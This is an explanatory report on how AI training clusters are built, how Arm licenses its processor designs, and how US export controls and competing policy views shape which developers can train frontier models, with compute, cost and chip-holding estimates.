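# AI chip design, Arm licences and export controls: who can train frontier models

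## What a training cluster is made of and who supplies its parts

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models of their time, and are trained with about as much computing as anyone has used. Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well. This takes at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. A few companies design these chips, fewer manufacture them, and the United States restricts which foreign buyers can get the best ones. Who can train a frontier model therefore depends partly on engineering and partly on contracts and export law.

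Developers train frontier models on clusters, which are thousands of servers wired together closely enough to work on one model at the same time. Accelerators do most of the arithmetic. These chips include the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. Each server also has a host processor, a general-purpose CPU that feeds data to the accelerators and runs ordinary software. One current system, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack (a cabinet full of servers) with 72 accelerators (Rubin GPUs) and 36 host processors (Vera CPUs), according to Nvidia's specifications. TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录* reports that such racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius by 18 November 2026.

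### One training job

Nvidia uses a hypothetical training job to show how many chips the new rack saves. The job is to train a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in one month. It would use every part of the cluster.

The training text starts out in storage. Nvidia's BlueField-4 chip handles storage traffic, networking and security so that the other processors don't have to. The Vera CPU then stages the data in batches where the GPUs can reach it and schedules the calculations. In its technical description of the system, Nvidia calls the CPU a "data engine" whose purpose is to keep the GPUs busy. The CPU does little of the training arithmetic, but if it falls behind, the far more expensive GPUs sit idle.

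A GPU runs each batch through the model, compares the model's predictions with the real text, and works backwards to find how a small change in each parameter would have reduced the error. Most of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers (matrices), which GPUs do quickly because they carry out thousands of multiplications at once. One Rubin GPU can perform 35 quadrillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, a very coarse format, and half as many on 8-bit numbers.

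The GPU can only work at that speed if its data arrives in time. The data comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM and can read 19.2 terabytes a second from it. In the time one byte takes to arrive, the GPU could do about 1,800 4-bit operations. This gap matters less for matrix multiplication, which uses each number many times once it is loaded. Other steps reuse their data much less, so memory limits their speed.

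Memory is also one reason a single GPU is never enough. At one byte each, 10 trillion parameters take up 10 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 Rubin GPUs. Training also requires storing several working values for every parameter, which usually take up more memory than the parameters themselves.

The developer splits the model across many GPUs and runs many copies of the split model on different parts of the data. The copies regularly have to add up the changes they have computed so that they all continue from the same parameters. Inside each rack, Nvidia's NVLink switches connect every GPU to every other at 3 terabytes a second per GPU. The switches also do some of the adding, which Nvidia says can cut this traffic by up to half. Between racks, the data travels through network cards and Ethernet or InfiniBand switches at 0.45 terabytes a second per GPU, about a seventh of the speed. Engineers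 therefore try to keep the parts of a model that exchange the most data within one rack.

A cluster repeats this cycle until it has processed all the training data. Nvidia specifies 40,000 Rubin GPUs, in about 555 racks, for a 100-megawatt data centre, and writes in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that customers can link hundreds of thousands of GPUs into effectively one computer. The usual measure of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. At full speed on 8-bit numbers, 40,000 Rubin GPUs would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 30 days. Real runs perform far fewer, because GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data and broken parts interrupt the work.

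Two of the chips in this system are Arm-based: their processor cores run the instruction set of Arm, a British company that designs processors.

| Part | Work in a training job | Arm-based? |
|---|---|---|
| Vera CPU | Stages data, schedules the GPUs' work | Yes: 88 Olympus cores, Nvidia's own design |
| Rubin GPU | Does the arithmetic | No |
| HBM4 memory | Supplies each GPU with numbers | No |
| NVLink 6 switch | Joins the 72 GPUs of a rack | Nvidia lists no Arm cores |
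| ConnectX-9 network card | Connects the GPUs to other racks | Nvidia lists no Arm cores |
| BlueField-4 | Handles storage, networking and security | Yes: 64 Neoverse V2 cores, Arm's design |
| Spectrum-6 switch | Carries Ethernet traffic between racks | Nvidia lists no Arm cores |

### From instruction set to server

An instruction set is the list of commands that a processor understands. Customers care which one a processor uses because machine code written for one instruction set does not run directly on another. The main ones for host processors are x86, which Intel and AMD use, and Arm. A newer alternative is RISC-V, an open standard that anyone may implement without paying for the instruction set. GPUs use different instruction sets. Nvidia's GPUs have their own, which programmers use through the company's CUDA software. A Rubin GPU is therefore not an Arm chip, even when it is paired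 with an Arm-based Vera CPU.

The instruction set does not specify how the circuits carry out the commands. Engineers decide that in the core design, the blueprint for one processor core. Arm licenses ready-made core designs to other companies. Those for data centres belong to its Neoverse family, which has a faster V series and a more efficient N series. Nvidia's previous host processor, Grace, had 72 Neoverse V2 cores. For Vera, Nvidia designed its own core, Olympus, which runs Arm's instructions, so the major versions of Linux and the common AI software work on it without changes. Nvidia kept Neoverse V2 for BlueField-4, so one rack holds both Arm's cores and Nvidia's own.

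Turning cores into a chip still takes a lot of work. For Vera, Nvidia had to join 88 cores to a shared cache (a small, fast store of recent data), controllers for up to 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory, and a fast link to the GPUs. Several cloud companies now have their own host processors based on Arm's instruction set, including Amazon's Graviton, Google's Axion and Microsoft's Cobalt, according to heise online's *ARM*. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists AMD, Intel and Huawei as competitors in accelerator design, along with cloud companies that have their own design teams, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Baidu.

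Most of these companies own no chip factory and send their completed designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Nvidia uses TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that TSMC makes the Rubin GPU with its 3-nanometre process, as two pieces of silicon with a total of 336 billion transistors. China's largest foundry is SMIC. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that foundries use to print the finest circuit patterns.

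The next step is packaging, which for most chips means little more than mounting the silicon and connecting it to the outside. An accelerator also needs its memory within a few millimetres of the processor. Nvidia uses TSMC's CoWoS technique, which places processor and memory stacks side by side on a common base with very dense wiring. Nvidia buys the memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A shortage of memory or packaging capacity can delay accelerators even when the foundry has processor silicon to spare.

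Contract manufacturers then do the final assembly and testing. Nvidia's include Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet. Two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU share a circuit board, two boards go into a tray, and each rack holds 18 of these trays, for a total of 72 GPUs. Server brands sell the racks under their own names. ASUS, one of these brands, plans to ship more of them in the last quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026).

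### Licensing an instruction set, licensing a core, buying a chip

A company that wants an Arm host processor can buy at different points in this supply chain, and what it gets varies a good deal.

The earliest point is an architecture licence, which lets a customer design its own cores that run Arm's instruction set. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware has quoted a 2013 agreement that gave the American chip designer Qualcomm the right to "design and have designed" such cores. Arm supplies little under this kind of licence. In 2013, AnandTech's *The ARM Diaries, Part 1* described the package as "a book and a bunch of tests". The tests check that the new core obeys Arm's specification. The customer has to find the engineers and bears the loss if the core turns out slow. At the time, only 15 of Arm's 320 licensees had an architecture licence.

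Most customers license a core design instead, which they build into their chip, and pay Arm a much higher royalty than they would on a core of their own, as SemiAnalysis' *Is Arm Desperate?* notes. A company can hold both kinds of licence. Nuvia, a start-up that Qualcomm later bought, did so, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm scores big win over Arm in contentious lawsuit*. Arm also offers the compute subsystem, a bigger package of cores that its own engineers have already connected and tested together. The Next Platform's *Arm Gets Closer To Creating Full-Blown Server CPU Designs* explains that the package probably costs more than separate designs, but the customer's chip reaches the market sooner and with less risk. Microsoft's Cobalt 200 is built on such a package, as Arm has told its shareholders.

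Arm did not sell finished chips until 2026. It announced its first, the Arm AGI CPU, on 24 March, with Meta as lead partner (Arm, 2026). Despite its name, the chip is a host processor, not an accelerator. TweakTown's *Arm creates history by building its first-ever CPU, the Arm AGI* reported that it has up to 136 Neoverse V3 cores and is made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. A buyer does not need its own chip designers, but has no say in the design.

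When Arm licenses its designs, it collects fees and then a royalty on every chip, while the customer pays the foundry and is left with any unsold stock. When Arm sells its own chip, it pays the foundry and bears the risk of unsold stock itself. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) lists purchase commitments, manufacturing defects and dependence on memory suppliers among the new risks, and acknowledges that customers may come to see a conflict of interest.

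Finished chips, core designs and architecture licences also differ in how a government can control access to them. Finished chips have to be shipped, so officials can count them and stop a consignment. A core design is information that its owner can send over the internet. The recipient can then order any number of chips from any foundry willing to make them, so a control has to take effect before the transfer. An architecture licence provides a specification and a legal right, which leaves officials even less to withhold later. If the licence ends, the customer may lose the right to sell its cores, but its engineers still know how to design them.

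### What an export control is

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain things to certain places or people without government permission, which is called an export licence. Export licences are separate from the licences Arm sells for its designs, and a company may well need both. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies the rules for chips; Britain has its own system. Controls can cover goods, software and technical knowledge. Emailing a controlled design abroad counts as an export, and under US law, explaining it to a foreign engineer inside the country often does too. US controls also cover American goods that a foreign owner wants to send on to a third country, and they can cover foreign products that contain enough controlled American parts or were made with certain American software or equipment.

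Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* shows how broad the US export rules are. The restrictions that the US government announced in August 2022 covered certain chips and the software, equipment and technology for making them. From October 2023, a seller could need a licence because of where the chips were going or because the buyer had a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A licence may also set conditions on how the customer installs, maintains and uses the product. The seller may need a US licence even for a Rubin GPU that is made at a Taiwanese foundry, assembled elsewhere in Asia and shipped to a buyer in a third country without entering the United States.

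## Four views of what decides who can train a frontier model

Export law is one of several things that can keep a developer from getting a large cluster, and people disagree about how much it matters. Some hold that the United States can keep Chinese developers from the frontier by denying them chips. Others think it gains more by selling chips than by blocking their sale. Critics of market power point out that a handful of suppliers and very high prices shut out most of the world's developers before any export rule applies. Many governments have decided that they can rely only on chips they design or make themselves. Nearly everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, Nvidia wants customers, and Qualcomm is a customer and rival of Arm.

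### Restrict: deny advanced chips to Chinese developers

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made the fullest case for restriction. He published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the best American ones on some tasks. DeepSeek said one training run cost about $6 million, and the news raised doubts about whether chip controls still served a purpose. Amodei argued that they mattered more than ever.

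The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers train them with more computing. Better methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Amodei observes that companies spend the saving on a smarter model rather than keeping it, because smarter models are worth so much. He guessed that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. On that trend, matching the previous year's American models should have cost a third or a quarter as much. DeepSeek's model was somewhat weaker, which Amodei counted as another factor of two, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal.

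Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips, and thought US enforcement of export controls would determine whether any Chinese company did too. He reasoned that smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but could hardly hide a hundred billion. If both countries built such AI at about the same time, China might put more of its talent and capital into military uses and pull ahead. If only the US and its allies built it, their AI could help to build its own successors, which might make a temporary lead last.

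In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI". He put China several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and expected the critical period for AI to fall within those years. On this reasoning, the controls only have to hold through that period, so they could work even if China eventually makes enough chips of its own.

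In May 2026 Chinese models were still close behind American ones. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates the American lead at several months or more, and attributes China's success to talented researchers, smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries, and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). The company believes that stopping the smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It doubts that better methods can replace chips, because researchers need computing power to run the experiments that produce those methods. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could catch up. The word "controllable" matters because *2028* also credits China with world-class talent, cheap energy and plenty of data, which Washington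 can do little about.

Amodei also connects export controls with safety. In February 2025 he told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that if the US and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward. In a September 2026 essay he called on the industry to slow itself down and asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) explains how the two requests fit together: on Anthropic's premises, the US can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down as well. In June 2026, however, Amodei listed chip controls among early policies that "are not enough".

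In Congress the argument is mostly military. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review chip exports to adversaries much as it reviews arms sales. In *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, he argued that Congress has a role whenever an export shifts America's military advantage, and that advanced chips "absolutely" do. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), he describes Alibaba and Tencent, which want to buy Nvidia's chips, as Chinese military companies. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the Senate version, expects the winner of the AI race to "determine the future of global military superiority", according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

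Policy groups in Washington have backed them. FDD Action urged committee members to vote for Mast's bill in *Support AI Overwatch Act, Other Key National Security Bills at HFAC Markup* (2026). Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, complain that Washington says it wants to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

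*Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in ChinAI, a newsletter about Chinese AI, questions the assumption that the next two years will decide the contest, and notes that the expected arrival of advanced AI systems has moved from 2026 to 2028. The change is smaller than it sounds, because Amodei originally wrote "2026-2027" and Anthropic now expects the systems to have arrived by 2028. Still, each delay weakens the case for restriction by giving China longer to build up its own chip industry.

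The view is also compatible with any result, because its supporters can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and point to smuggling and distillation if they keep up. Testing it requires knowing how much computing power Chinese developers obtained by each route and what they did with it.

### Sell: keep the world on American hardware

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, was the best-known opponent of the controls. In Taipei in May 2025, he called them a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, while Chinese competitors had gained government support and a reason to work harder.

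This argument is as much about software as about chips. Every program written for Nvidia's CUDA software makes Nvidia's chips more useful to the next buyer and makes switching to another supplier harder. China has a large share of the world's AI researchers. If they cannot get American chips, they will write for Huawei's, and Huawei will have a protected home market whose revenue pays for better products. A ban would therefore cause a temporary shortage in China but create a lasting competitor that can sell those products in other countries.

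David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, made much the same case in 2025. He defended sales of less advanced chips to China, arguing that they would keep Huawei from having the whole Chinese market to itself, and proposed judging who is winning by market share. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that year that the US should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Lawfare summarises the administration's theory as a bet that the US gains more from billions in revenue for its chipmakers and a 25% tariff for its Treasury than from leaving the market to Chinese suppliers.

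The chip industry agrees for its own reasons. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, warned in July 2023 that broad, unilateral restrictions could weaken American companies, disrupt supply chains and provoke Chinese retaliation. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged lawmakers to keep new chip controls out of the annual defence bill to avoid harming the industry.

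Amodei finds the appeal to an American "tech stack" absurd. He compares it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the casings. The comparison only works for someone who already thinks AI is about to become that dangerous, and a large part of the disagreement is about whether it is. According to Rhodium Group, Huang and his allies regard AI that helps build better AI as another step in the technology's ordinary development. If they are right, customer relationships that last for decades are very valuable, but market share in the 2030s hardly matters if such AI soon gives one country a decisive lead.

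Rhodium Group's scenarios allow a rough comparison of the two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies. Under the tighter one, Washington shuts down smuggling and unapproved renting and withdraws its permission to sell China the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. In 2027 the US would have about 7 times as much computing as Chinese firms under the looser policy and 12 times as much under the tighter one. By 2030 a great deal depends on how many chips China makes for itself:

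| US policy | American advantage in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with approved renting | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter, with strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang was right that tight controls make Chinese production take off, the looser policy should be paired with slow Chinese growth and the tighter one with fast growth. In these estimates, the US then has a fivefold advantage in computing in 2030 under either policy, and a bigger lead in 2027 under the tighter one. A faster Chinese build-up than Rhodium modelled would change that. Otherwise, the case for selling has to rest on what the ratio leaves out, such as revenue and whose chips the rest of the world uses.

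Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after a personal scandal. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026) reported that members of both parties then called for tougher limits on China's access to chips. The sales camp lost its most effective advocate, although the scandal has no bearing on whether his economic arguments were right.

### Market power: a few suppliers decide who gets chips

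The arguments for restriction and for sales are both about China. A developer in Nairobi or Lyon may be free to buy any chip and still have no prospect of training a frontier model, because very few organisations can spend the tens of billions of dollars in Amodei's figures. In the ChinaTalk interview, he put the number of companies making such models at three to five in the US and one in China. Universities stopped being able to compete years ago. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that companies' models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than academic ones.

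*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, 2023) gives an economic reason to expect few companies to survive. Training is a fixed cost that doesn't depend on how many customers a company has. If training costs F and each answer costs c to produce, a company that sells q answers has an average cost of F/q + c. If training costs $10 billion, a company selling a trillion answers needs one cent from each to cover it, while a rival selling a tenth as many needs ten cents. The bigger company can undercut the smaller one and use the proceeds to train its next model.

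Money alone does not decide who gets chips, because they are often scarce. A supplier with more orders than chips has to choose whom to serve first, and a cloud company that wants 100,000 accelerators is a more attractive customer than a start-up that wants 500. Some American politicians have also worried about who gets chips first. WBIW notes that Banks's earlier GAIN AI Act would have made chips available to American companies before sellers could export them to China.

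Many developers therefore get their computing through a larger partner. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported that some of the agreements tying OpenAI and Anthropic to Microsoft, Amazon and Google required the developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had warned in April 2024 that companies that control critical inputs might restrict access to protect themselves from competition. In June 2024, France's Autorité de la concurrence named price fixing, restricted supply and unfair contract terms as possible risks in the chip market. It was also concerned about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

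In a similar complaint about host processors, Qualcomm told competition authorities in 2025 that Arm, after decades of licensing its technology openly, was restricting access to help its own chip business. Arm denies this. A company that sells chips and also owns the instruction set its customers' software needs has a motive to keep its best designs for itself or charge rivals more for them.

The authorities' reports mostly describe what could go wrong. The French opinion, for example, was a market study and did not find that Nvidia had broken the law. Physical supply also limits what competition policy can do. A regulator can stop a supplier from favouring one customer over another, but that does not produce more high-bandwidth memory, and new chip designers have to order from the same few foundries as everyone else.

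### Self-reliance: build at home

A developer that relies on foreign chips can lose access to them when a foreign government changes its rules. Nvidia could legally sell its H800 chip to China under the 2022 rules, but not after they were tightened in October 2023. The Trump administration later allowed sales of the H200, and American lawmakers are trying to tighten the rules again. Anyone planning several years of data centres in Shanghai has good reason to want a supplier whose sales Washington cannot block.

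Chinese leaders wanted a domestic chip industry well before the chip controls. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip investment fund years earlier. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should master high-end chips and basic software and build an AI system of hardware and software under its own control. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher whom Stan quotes, observes that once people describe AI as the technology that decides national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Liu was criticising Amodei, but his reasoning also explains why Beijing would rather not depend on an American company for chips.

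China's officials sound different when they address Washington. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reported that a spokesman for the Chinese embassy asked the US to "respect the law of the market economy and free trade rules". The two messages can be reconciled, since China can buy foreign chips while it learns to do without them. But Chinese companies and the Chinese state do not always want the same thing. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to become self-reliant. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting more American chips "huge, really huge" and denied that imports would slow China's own efforts.

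Other governments have narrower aims:

- **European Union:** The Chips Act, in force since September 2023, aims to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. In February 2025 the European Commission also proposed "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each.
- **Japan:** The government is paying for much of Rapidus, a foundry founded in 2022 that planned to start mass production of 2-nanometre chips in 2027 with technology from IBM.
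- **India:** A programme that began in 2021 subsidises chip factories and chip design. Another, approved in 2024, gives Indian developers cheaper access to accelerators.

These programmes provide different kinds of independence. A European gigafactory full of Nvidia chips gives European developers a place to train, but the US could still refuse to supply the next generation. A Japanese foundry protects against disruption in Taiwan but designs no accelerators. Complete independence would require making everything from lithography machines to memory. The US has not achieved that either, since it depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese foundries and South Korean memory.

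### Which views fit together

Supporters of chip restrictions and supporters of chip sales agree on more than the debate in Washington suggests. Anthropic wants the US government to promote exports of American AI, and Mast's bill would speed up exports to allies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). Both camps want India and Europe to use American chips. They disagree about sales to China and to countries from which chips might reach China.

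The sales view is harder to combine with the complaint about market power. Huang and Sacks count it a success when developers everywhere find American technology too hard to leave, while the French authority lists dependence on CUDA among its worries. Both are describing the same thing, so a policy that loosened Nvidia's hold on developers would also weaken the influence that exports are supposed to bring. Advocates of restriction face a milder conflict, because their policy is easiest to enforce when only a few companies make the chips.

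Self-reliance is at first compatible with concern about market power, because a new Japanese foundry or European chip designer gives buyers another choice. But a government that has spent billions on a national champion may be less keen on competition afterwards. Self-reliance also overlaps with restriction, since Beijing and the American hawks both want China to buy fewer American chips. Each side expects to benefit, but they disagree about how quickly Chinese factories will fill the gap.

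### The questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept from a powerful China or a powerful Nvidia. The rest depends on questions of fact:

1. **Does the number of chips decide who reaches the frontier?** Restriction assumes that it does. If skill and better methods can make up for a large shortage, denying chips achieves much less.
2. **Does competition among AI chip designers widen access?** Critics of market power hope that Google, Amazon, AMD and others will bring prices down. Shared foundries and memory suppliers may prevent it.
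3. **Does training depend on Arm processors?** If x86 or RISC-V host processors do the job as well, Arm has little power to keep anyone from training.
4. **Can Arm favour its own chips over its customers' designs?** Qualcomm says that it already does. The answer depends on Arm's contracts as well as its motives.
5. **What do export rules let Chinese firms get from Arm?** A Chinese company that can license the best cores has less to build for itself.
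6. **Which AI chips do US rules let Chinese developers buy?** Both American camps argue about a policy that has changed several times, so it matters what the law now allows.
7. **Do the rules reach rented and smuggled chips?** Anthropic blames these routes for China's continued success. If they are small, that explanation fails.
8. **Can Chinese-designed chips replace American ones?** Huang feared that bans would make Huawei a world-class rival, while Amodei expects China to stay years behind.
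9. **Can public money give other countries the means to train?** Subsidies can pay for factories and data centres, but a frontier model also needs a steady supply of the newest chips.

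## Does the number of chips decide who reaches the frontier?

Supporters of restricting chip sales assume that a developer with more chips can reliably make a better model. Training time and cost are simple to estimate from the size of the model, the amount of training data and the speed of the chips, but the quality of the resulting model is much harder to predict.

### How long a training run takes

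In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The FLOP needed to train one are about

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations again, which makes six. Nvidia's hypothetical model, with 10 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it were dense.

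Many large models are instead mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and N counts only those. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. The research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies about 36 trillion tokens. A dense model of the same size trained on as many tokens would have needed more than ten times as much computing.

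The running time is

T = C / (n × s × u)

where n is the number of chips, s the peak speed of each, and u the share of that speed the developer achieves. Take a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and suppose they manage 40% of it. Together they do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and finish in 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

The chip in this example is roughly Nvidia's H100, from 2022, working on 16-bit numbers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts Nvidia's later B200 at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100, and its successor, the B300, is about as fast as the B200 at 16-bit arithmetic. The run would take 116 days with 100,000 B300s and about 17 days with Rubin GPUs and 8-bit numbers. Part of that gain comes from the lower precision, though, and 40% of peak speed is harder to reach on a faster chip.

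The B300 run would use 278 million GPU-hours. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a November 2026 rental price of $7.19 an hour, which would put the run's cost at $2 billion. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes $1.50 to $3 an hour for an H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 for China. At those prices, the 290-day run would cost between $1 billion and $2.1 billion. The B300 run would finish almost six months sooner, at a cost near the top of that range.

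A developer can't make up for a shortage of chips by training for years. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because chips and methods improve in the meantime and a rival can start later and still finish with a better model. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch expects frontier developers to reach the nine-month limit around 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. After that, bigger runs will require more chips or faster ones.

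### What frontier runs have used

American developers rarely publish the figures needed for these formulas. Epoch estimates the computing used to train a model from its parameters and training data where it can, and otherwise from the chips the developer used and how long it used them. For some models, Epoch infers the computing from benchmark scores. Estimates made this way can't be used to test whether more computing leads to better scores, because they are based on the assumption that it does.

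The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% range: four to six). If that trend continues, the largest run of late 2026 would take around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to put the cost of the most expensive training run up to July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. This figure covers energy and wear on the chips, which together cost less than renting the chips from a cloud company.

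DeepSeek's claim to have spent about $6 million on one training run also looks plausible. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Within Denain and Wu's price range, and with chips running at 15–35% of peak, that would cost between $4 million and $19 million.

The table compares the computing power used to train each model with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The last column shows how confident Epoch is in the computing estimate.

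| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Index score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Likely |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 | Confident |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 | Likely |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Speculative |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Speculative |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 | Likely |

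R1 matched Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the training compute. The comparison favours R1, which reasons at length before it answers, while the tested version of Grok 3 does not. But GPT-5 also beat Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of the compute, and Kimi K2 Thinking came within two or three points of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth. The compute estimates would have to be very wrong for the size of the final training run to explain these scores. Epoch's figures for Grok 3 range only from 3.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²⁶.

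### Most chips do other work

The final run is a small part of what a developer does with its chips. Before it, researchers train many smaller models to find out which ideas work, generate artificial training data, and sometimes train large models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared final runs with total spending on computing for research and development (R&D). They used company filings for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

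| Developer | R&D computing | Period | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |

The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40% of its training total comes from one video model, which might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

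Reinforcement learning makes the 6 × N × D rule less useful. In this later stage of training, the model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The chips spend much of their time generating these attempts, which uses them far less efficiently than processing existing text. Two runs with the same number of FLOP can therefore need very different amounts of chip time.

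OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between R&D and serving its products in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, they used about 5% of OpenAI's computing. A chip shortage may therefore lead to fewer experiments or slower service before it affects the final run.

### Who has the chips

Epoch counts computing in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. For developers, it starts from the electrical power they have disclosed, and fills the gaps with financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. ChinaTalk's estimate for China adds up every known source of chips. These are the results, with 90% ranges:

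| Who uses the chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |
| All Chinese organisations | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

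The figures for the five American developers are from December 2025 and already well out of date. OpenAI's computing grew about 17-fold in the previous two years, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023.

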